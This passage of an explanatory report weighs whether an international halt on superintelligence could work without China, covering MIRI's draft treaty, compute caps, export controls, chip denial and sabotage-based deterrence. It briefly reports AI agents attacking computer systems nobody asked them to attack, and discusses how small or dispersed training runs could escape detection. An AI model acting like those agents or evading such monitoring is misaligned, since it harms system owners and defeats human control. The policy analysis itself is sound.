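# Whether a global halt on superintelligence could work without China

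## What a global halt would require and when one state can defeat it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many AI companies have said they intend to build one. Some researchers expect the builders to lose control of it, with human extinction as a possible result, so several groups have proposed that governments stop the work by international agreement until somebody knows how to do it safely. A halt here means an enforced stop to the training and research that would bring superintelligence closer. People could still use existing AI models, and companies could still build narrow systems for jobs such as medical diagnosis or driving.

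A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a superintelligence built in one country would, if the proposers of a halt are right, endanger all the others. A holdout is a state that stays outside a halt and keeps the right to develop AI. China is the obvious one to worry about, since most work at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time) happens there or in the United States.

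### The agreement drafted at MIRI

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built by present methods to end in catastrophe, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is useful for the question of holdouts because it includes numbers.

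The limits apply to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers measure a training run by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must declare it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, use only approved techniques and wait for written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train freely below 10²² FLOP. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that predate the agreement, because developers have already published many of these models and cannot recall them. The coalition's technical officials could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

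These caps are deliberately low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can say how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that a limit set too high might fail before anyone could correct it. Their definitions also include a presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the resulting model can do.

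A second set of rules covers hardware, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any group of chips stronger than 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one place or linked closely enough to work together, has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each member state has 120 days to find and register its own groups. The threshold is low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab.

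Rules like these are conceivable only because so few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the vast majority. TSMC of Taiwan has around 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns onto silicon. Two or three firms, mainly South Korean and American, dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Packaging plants join the processor and memory into one unit, and other firms test it and build it into servers. A government that controls any of these steps can use export controls, which are laws that require companies to get a licence before shipping chips or tools to a named country. China has the beginnings of its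 own supply chain.

Caps on training alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, better AI chips and training spread over many sites. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could police these limits, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

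An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, has authority over all of it. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body that runs the inspections. Other states join later. Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that refuse and may, as a last resort, attack their AI facilities. A member can withdraw on twelve months' notice. This design assumes that China takes part. Without China, the council would lose one of its two founding members and the inspection system would lose half its inspectors, so a halt without China would need a different agreement.

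### From chips to training runs

One formula links the chips that a state holds to the models that it could train:

training FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip delivers in practice. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% utilisation, an H100 rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 3.5×10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a 100-day run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap needs about 290 such chips.

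Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is a convenient marker for the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated that training it took 5×10²⁶ FLOP and had published no larger estimate as of September 2025. A run of that size needs about 145,000 chips. The estimate is more than a year old, and the frontier has probably moved up since.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 100 days | Price of the chips |
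|---|---|---|---|
| Level at which monitoring starts | 10²² | 3 | $90,000 |
| Cap on further training of older models | 10²³ | 29 | $0.9 million |
| Cap on new models | 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 3×10²⁴ | 870 | $27 million |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5×10²⁴ | 1,450 | $45 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5×10²⁶ | 145,000 | $4.5 billion |

The prices are based on the 2025 cost of 16 H100s and exclude buildings, power and networking. They also cover only one successful training run, not the experiments before it. Other assumptions would change the chip counts somewhat. At the rates above, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may stay unregistered, would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, estimate two years. Under any of these assumptions, Grok 4's training compute is 500 times the cap.

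Exceeding the treaty's caps is therefore much easier than reaching the frontier. A mid-sized company could afford to do it and might escape detection. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, given their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A forbidden run on 290 chips falls between these last two sizes, so it might go unnoticed, whereas a secret programme on the scale of Grok 4 would be visible from the start. A state that openly refuses to join has no need to hide, but it would still need far more hardware to compete with the best models of 2025 than to exceed the caps.

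A holdout could narrow the gap over time as AI training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match 2025's Grok 4 in a little under six years. Progress might well be slower under a halt, since the holdout would have to make the discoveries largely alone, without new published work from the countries that had stopped. But those countries could not count on progress stopping, so they would have to keep reassessing what the holdout could train even if it never acquired another chip.

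### When a holdout is pivotal

Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving it. A halt on superintelligence, by contrast, would fail if even one state built it, on the proposers' premise that the first superintelligence would be a catastrophe wherever it appeared. Most states, however, could not build one, and their refusal to sign would do little direct harm.

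The dangerous level is the capability at which an AI system could cause the catastrophe that the halt is meant to prevent. A pivotal holdout is a state outside the halt that could reach this level by itself and that others could not stop by any means they were willing to use. To identify one, it helps to ask whether a state could reach the dangerous level, whether it could do so without foreign supplies, whether it could withstand pressure, and whether its absence would make others leave the halt.

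Building superintelligence takes chips, electricity, engineers and time, but nobody knows how much of each. xAI trained a model with around 5×10²⁶ FLOP and no catastrophe followed, which suggests that the dangerous level of training compute was higher, at least with the methods of 2025. Nobody knows how much higher. Two analysts who agree about China's chip supply can therefore disagree about whether China is pivotal, because one expects the next tenfold increase in training compute to produce superintelligence and the other thinks even a thousandfold increase would not.

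Other countries can put pressure on a state that depends on foreign supplies, provided that the suppliers join the halt and stick to it. But an embargo works slowly, because AI chips typically stay in service for a few years. The state could still use the chips it already has, any that its own factories can make, and any computing power it rents abroad.

Pressure can mean sanctions, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. A state's ability to withstand it depends on its economy and armed forces, above all on whether it has nuclear weapons. Outsiders would apply more pressure the more they feared superintelligence. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, an estimate they say many experts share. A government that believed this estimate ought to accept risks that a sceptical government would never consider. The two governments could therefore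 disagree about whether a particular holdout could be stopped or would defeat the halt.

The question about others leaving is meant to cover states that would never build a superintelligence themselves. Such a state can still defeat a halt indirectly, without chips or factories, because governments will keep to a halt only while they believe their rivals are not pulling ahead. If a country of modest means stays out and a stronger rival then refuses to remain bound, the halt has failed, even though the first country could not have broken it alone.

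None of these answers is permanent. The MIRI draft allows for a halt lasting decades, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if all chips and chip factories were gone. That is slow enough for others to notice and intervene, but the country could still finish before the halt ended.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no governments are negotiating a halt. The United States and China have held much more limited talks about AI. After a three-day summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a channel the two governments could use to contact each other about serious AI incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because President Trump's administration uses "super intelligence"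 to mean AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give.

Trump immediately ruled out a slowdown. The United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", he told reporters that Saturday, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed the country led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and said he did not want to open American work to the Chinese.

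MIRI has sketched a staged route to its proposed agreement. In the first stage, the United States and China would renounce AI attacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking AI hardware at home. The next stage would add secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The September measures announced by the two countries include a channel but not hardware tracking or advance notice, which a halt would depend on.

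Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, but he insisted that competition between the two countries would go on as before, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will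 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi called more broadly for joint work to keep AI under human control. The military understanding concerns the use of AI and does not limit its development, so either government could honour it in full while training a superintelligence.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But back in Washington on 20 November, he said that it might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China, so his support for guardrails was new, but an agreement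 without content cannot count as a step towards a halt.

The next occasion is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, Florida, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump says Xi will attend.

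## The argument that a halt needs China's consent

Nearly every plan for a halt centres on both the United States and China, although the two countries have agreed on nothing that would slow AI development. Scher and colleagues consider an agreement viable only if both countries join. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

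In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares set out the institute's case against building superintelligence. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Like Scher and colleagues' draft, it would bind China only if China signed, and it has the same caps on training, but it gives China less power. Its 15-member council has seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most matters by majority, so it could order an inspection of a Chinese data centre even if China objected. Scher and colleagues' draft would let China veto the inspection.

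Less drastic plans make the same assumption. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July report that calls for a slowdown and a deal among all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI, also treats a deal with China as necessary for success, but predicts that the plan will struggle to secure one because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

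The case for needing China's consent has four premises:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.
2. China is the only state besides the United States with its own frontier developers, its own chip industry and a large home market.
3. Other states could not force China to stop at a cost they would accept.
4. If China carried on, the United States would not stay stopped.

China's developers, chips and market are not enough to show that it could reach the dangerous level by itself, so the argument has a gap. If China could, and nobody could force it to stop, it would be a pivotal holdout whatever the United States did. If it could not, the premise about American behaviour matters most, because Chinese progress might still draw American companies back into the race.

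### Danger from anywhere, and China's unusual position

Nobody can directly test the claim that any superintelligence would endanger everyone, because no superintelligence exists. A reliable way to control systems much more capable than their makers would refute the claim, at least as it applies to accidents. Scher and colleagues think nobody is close to finding one. They would consider lifting the halt once researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

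Even a controllable superintelligence could endanger its owner's rivals. Scher and colleagues expect that it might bring unmatched economic, military or technological power. Washington and Beijing could therefore each fear the other's superintelligence without believing that it would kill everyone.

China now has a combination of developers, chips and market, but this could change. The premise would fail if Chinese developers fell far behind, if China's factories could not supply them, or if a third country acquired the same combination. In the last case, a halt would need the third country's consent as well as China's.

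China's chip industry is another reason its consent matters. In a post about states that refuse to join, MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stayed out, the coalition would lose this advantage, because China could eventually sell its own chips to other holdouts.

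### Whether anyone could force China to stop

The premise about coercion is empirical, except that what a government would "accept" depends on how much it fears superintelligence. The premise would be false if outsiders halted a major Chinese AI project by sabotage or economic pressure, and China neither retaliated seriously nor started again.

China's nuclear weapons make attacks on its data centres dangerous. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025 and was adding about 100 a year. Independent analysts spotted a large expansion of its forces in 2021. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese white paper of November 2025 neither acknowledged the expansion outright nor explained the thinking behind it.

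The United States has several times as many warheads as China, but this may not help it much. The Arms Control Association published an account of a US–China wargame that researchers ran 15 times, with members of the American intelligence community playing China. Seven of the China teams used nuclear weapons. They knew that the United States could inflict catastrophic damage, and were as willing to use them when facing 1,000 American warheads as when facing 300. A wargame in which Americans play Chinese leaders is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an attack on a data centre. Still, the result counts against any plan that relies on American nuclear superiority to make China back down.

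China can also retaliate through trade. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and several carmakers abroad paused production for lack of magnets. In October it announced much wider controls. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed a truce, and China suspended the wider controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

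Washington gave up a technology restriction within weeks when China threatened its supply of minerals. The episode is less informative about a halt than it looks, because neither government thought its survival was at stake. A government that expected superintelligence to destroy it would presumably accept a mineral shortage. A government that saw superintelligence as one of several serious risks might not, and other countries in the coalition would face the same shortage with less reason to endure it.

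### How the drafts treat states that refuse

Both draft treaties first give countries an incentive to join. Only members may own or make AI chips that could contribute to a superintelligence, and they must do so under supervision. In MIRI's post, the incentives also include access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses and help with costs for poorer countries.

Treaty members would penalize a state outside the treaty by withholding AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and they would need approval to sell it other advanced chips. They would also forbid their own citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere. MIRI's post suggests banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out, so that companies there could not profit by skipping safety rules.

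If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared this treatment to how the world deals with North Korea.

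Scher and colleagues concede that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. China would not face UN sanctions, because it could veto them in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for using force: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Unlike China, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

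Denying China chips might work better than general sanctions, since training frontier models depends far more on specialised imports than building North Korea's bombs did. But the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, so part of the penalty for refusing to join a halt is already in place, and China has had years to prepare for the rest.

The existing restrictions give the coalition something to offer. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, so China could gain supervised access to American chips that it cannot now buy freely if it joined. The United States could, however, use the Executive Council to veto each sale of chipmaking equipment.

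MIRI writes in its post that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", but also that it is vital for countries with very large numbers of advanced chips to join. It expects economic incentives to bring in most of these countries because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so part of the pressure comes from China's market. The post has no separate plan for a halt in which China is the country under pressure, and the tools it proposes look much better suited to weaker states.

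### Whether the United States would stay stopped

MIRI's post warns that countries with their own computing hardware may abandon a halt and join the race if they are not certain they can stop an outside project. If American companies stopped and China refused to, the United States would be the clearest example of such a country. In September, Trump refused to slow AI development while claiming a lead of at least a year, which suggests he would be even less willing to do so if the United States were behind. The premise would be false if Washington kept strict limits for years while Chinese models visibly overtook American ones, but nobody has had the chance to observe this.

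But the premise is hard to reconcile with the belief behind the halt. Scher pointed out in his talk that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would destroy its builder along with everyone else. A government that was sure of this would gain nothing by resuming the race, even if a Chinese project were close to success, and would do better to try to stop that project.

American leaders would have a reason to resume only if they thought their own superintelligence might turn out well. They could easily think so, since someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction also sees a 90% chance that people survive, possibly under the rule of whoever built the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues allow for this reasoning. They expect that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

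Strong belief in the danger would also weaken the premise about coercion. Both draft treaties describe a superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and a government that took this literally might risk war with China to stop it from building one. China's consent therefore matters most to governments that fear superintelligence enough to halt but not enough to risk a nuclear war over it. Most governments that joined a halt would probably be in this position.

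### A wartime coalition instead of nonproliferation

Many of the drafts' rules come from nuclear treaties, but MIRI's essay *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to military alliances between rivals. It lists seven. In the earliest, Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry in 481 BC to fight Persia. In the most recent, the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against Islamic State. One example is from China, where the Communists and the Nationalists interrupted a civil war to resist Japan.

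Nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to more states and to terrorists, but doesn't stop the states that already have it. MIRI wants to stop the leading powers too, before any of them builds a superintelligence. It agrees with the policy researcher Helen Toner that preventing the spread of dangerous AI is difficult while the frontier keeps advancing. MIRI also doubts that threats would deter everyone, since some powerful people will always believe they can win the race. Members of a halt would have to make winning impossible, as wartime allies set out to defeat an enemy, and this might be very expensive. US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40% of annual output.

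The choice of model affects how the United States would deal with China. Under nonproliferation, China could be one of the countries that the others try to contain. In a wartime coalition, it would be an ally and would have to agree to take part.

One objection is that rivals join forces only against a threat they both believe in. MIRI replies that the two governments need not be equally convinced. It thinks one could plausibly be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other was unsure enough to hesitate. MIRI admits that the threat may not seem clear, external or even defeatable, but expects it to become clearer with time.

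History gives this reply limited support. In most of MIRI's examples, the enemy had armies in the field before the rivals joined forces, and Churchill allied with the Soviet Union only after Germany had invaded it. Superintelligence might arrive without such a warning. Until someone built a superintelligence, the coalition's main opponents would be its own members' AI companies and research programmes.

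Scher and colleagues suggest a better answer, which is that governments could support a halt even if they weren't worried about losing control of AI. They might fear war, mass unemployment or a rival with overwhelming power. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to build superintelligence first, a halt they could verify would protect them even if they thought extinction unlikely. The United States would be harder to persuade on these grounds because it would be giving up a lead, which Scher and colleagues count as a drawback of their plan. The country that was ahead would therefore need a stronger fear than its rival, though not necessarily the same one. Neither Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" in November nor Xi's call to keep AI under human control shows a fear strong enough for a halt.

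Keeping the coalition together could be harder than forming it. None of the seven alliances MIRI cites lasted more than ten years, but a halt might have to last for decades. MIRI accepts that coalitions survive only as long as the threat does. A successful halt would make the threat less visible, because no new and more alarming systems would appear, and one member might decide that it could now build superintelligence safely. To make leaving harder, Scher and colleagues suggest fitting registered chip clusters with switches that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Both governments would have to agree to install them.

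## The argument that China could be stopped without its consent

The case for needing China's consent assumes that nobody could hold China back without consequences they would find unacceptable. Two groups of writers think somebody could. One would keep China short of advanced chips so that it stays well behind the United States. The other expects the great powers to threaten to wreck any project that comes close to superintelligence. Neither group was defending a global halt, and both arguments, as written, fall short of what a halt needs.

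### Denial: keeping China behind

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known case for denial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow down because AI systems were starting to build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He would first place outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

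Amodei argues in the central passage of his essay that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects pull ahead, so Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

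He expects this to work because better models have so far required more compute. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which he wrote that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than America's without American hardware. He conceded that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Chhabra (2025) had made a similar case to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, testifying that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

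The hardware side of the argument comes from Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview headlined "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia", he disputed the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. If McGuire is right about Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, the coalition could keep a large advantage in compute by refusing to sell to China.

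A second part of the argument is that China would slow down if America did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they distil American models, copy methods American companies have already proved, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The article puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months without this help. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait for it too, and the gap might barely change. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also argues that the United States has more room to slow down than its politicians assume.

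The same estimates suggest a limit to what denial can achieve. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's top companies have about 16 times the compute of China's, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the pattern held at higher ratios, a 100-to-1 advantage would give a lead of about 22 months at the recent pace of progress. That is roughly the year or two that Amodei asks for, but far short of the decades a halt might have to last.

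### A lead is not a halt

Amodei's plan works if China stays behind American companies, which keep advancing. Under a halt, the frontier would stop advancing, so a holdout that kept improving, however slowly, would eventually pass it. Denial could support a halt only if it kept China below the dangerous level for as long as the halt lasted.

A simple model shows how demanding this is. Suppose that reaching the dangerous level takes K times more compute than China's largest possible training run, and that China never gains another chip. Suppose also that better methods divide the compute needed by a factor *a* every year. China then reaches the dangerous level after

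years = log K / log *a*

If methods improve threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold shortfall lasts about two years and a thousandfold shortfall a little over six. If Chinese researchers, cut off from American work, improved methods only 1.5-fold a year, the same shortfalls would last about six and 17 years. The wait becomes endless only if methods stop improving altogether (*a* = 1). The model leaves out chip wear, which would help the coalition, and China's own chip production, which would hurt it. Nobody knows K, but if it is in the millions, denial might hold for a generation.

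Advocates of denial do not claim that it would keep China from ever developing advanced AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank that defends export controls, says they exist to slow and degrade China's progress at the frontier, "not erase it entirely". AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* treats China's development of advanced AI as inevitable, even if China remains behind. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of denial, wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) noted. He also rejects the halt that others might use denial to support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI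 first.

### Can a coalition keep denying?

Denying China advanced chips requires a government willing to enforce the controls for years, and Washington has wavered. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's somewhat older H200. Beijing has avoided buying the H200 to build up its own industry. Trump's administration had held back from tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies can also rent American chips remotely. China could respond to stricter enforcement by cutting off rare earths, and American data centres rely on Chinese components. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as still undecided between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly,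 and considered something in between most likely.

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted tighter controls before any slowdown how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that American anxiety about China does not follow the measured gap, which has persisted for a year while commentators kept announcing that China was catching up. If she is right, a bigger lead might never produce the slowdown that is supposed to justify it. The habit of treating any lead as too small dates back to at least 2024, when *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the Situational Awareness essay series on superintelligence, argued that every month of lead would matter for safety because a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution.

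Denial also hinders the cooperation that Amodei ultimately wants. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan. In WYSO's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side while Washington was restricting China's access to compute. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes using the restrictions as a bargaining chip. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's supplies to win a mutual deal. This use of export controls is more plausible than permanent denial, but it is a way of obtaining China's consent, and it works only if Washington would really lift the restrictions in return.

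Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, suggests that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that if China believed American companies were near human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Denial would then have provoked the kind of attack that the second school of thought hopes to make a source of stability.

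### Deterrence: threatening to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They argue that other states would have a reason to sabotage the project whether or not its builder could control the superintelligence, and that a government that foresaw this would not start the project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

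The threat is a ladder of steps, which states would make known to one another in advance:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI projects are doing.
2. Saboteurs covertly spoil training runs or damage equipment.
3. If the project continues, the attacks become open, with cyberattacks on data centres and disruption of the chip supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centres or the power plants that feed them.
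5. At the top, a state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Most of the deterrence should come from the lowest steps of escalation. A government that discovers corrupted training runs and suspects worse to come has a reason to negotiate before the conflict reaches missile strikes.

For this to work, each side must see enough of what the other is doing to tell an ordinary commercial model from a bid for dominance. The clearest sign of such a bid, on this argument, is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next with little human help. Each side must also know what its rival would not tolerate, and believe that the rival can monitor it well enough to enforce that limit. After an attack, the victim has to recognise that its AI project was the target, because a blackout at a power station could otherwise look like the start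 of a war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such a balance to be stable because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Frontier training depends on huge buildings, steady electricity and thousands of machines working together. States could reinforce the balance by deliberately leaving these sites open to disruption, and perhaps by installing off-switches under joint control. Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist between the major powers, and are not calling for attacks. They contrast this balance with plans to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence, and with the idea that one group might use advanced AI to destroy the world's AI chips.

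MAIM is not a halt either, because it would let the powers keep improving their AI at a similar, monitored pace and would forbid only a sprint for dominance. To enforce a halt, the coalition would have to threaten sabotage over work that China regards as normal business. The threat would also no longer be mutual, because a coalition that had stopped its own frontier projects would have none for China to sabotage in return. China would have to retaliate against something else, such as trade, power grids or armed forces. On the other hand, such a coalition could truthfully say it was not trying to get ahead, which might make its threat easier for Beijing to tolerate.

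### Objections and replies

David Abecassis of MIRI, who co-wrote the institute's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that recursion is too vague a line and comes too late. It happens gradually and inside companies, so by the time outsiders agreed that it had begun, they might have only weeks to act. In September, Amodei wrote publicly that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, and the Chinese government replied with a complaint about hegemony. If recursion were a clear trigger, his statement should have drawn a sharper response, though press statements would not reveal any covert sabotage by China.

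The obvious remedy is an earlier line that outsiders can measure, such as a cap on training compute. But a lower line weakens deterrence, because the less obviously a forbidden project threatens anyone's survival, the harder it is to believe that a government would bomb a nuclear power over it.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Satellite images can be used to count buildings but not to detect a better algorithm. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, at some loss of efficiency, and could put the most important one underground. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that frontier projects are large and that spies can get inside them in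 many ways. This is convincing for a programme with 100,000 chips, which Scher and colleagues also think would be hard to hide. It is much weaker for one with 1,000, and dangerous projects would move towards that size as compute requirements fell. An underground data centre is a lesser problem, because digging one takes years and a rival could act before it opened.

Sabotage might also achieve little. Engineers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy and rebuild a wrecked data centre, and most of them would survive an attack. A state enforcing a halt this way would have to keep attacking for as long as the halt lasted, and China would learn from each attack.

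The most serious objection is that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a government refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. Under MAIM, a government is supposed to attack first if it sees a rival cross the line. If that rival is China, fear of nuclear retaliation could stop the coalition from carrying out its threat, in which case MAD would protect the Chinese project.

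Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states already have both the means and the motive to attack one another's AI projects, so refusing to plan for sabotage would leave the danger in place without agreed steps or warnings. They also think a well-maintained balance would discourage escalation, as they believe MAD did. This is a good reason for governments that expect sabotage to want clear signals, but it does not show that the threat would work. An opponent may not believe a threat even if it is clearly signaled.

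### Spreading the power to intervene

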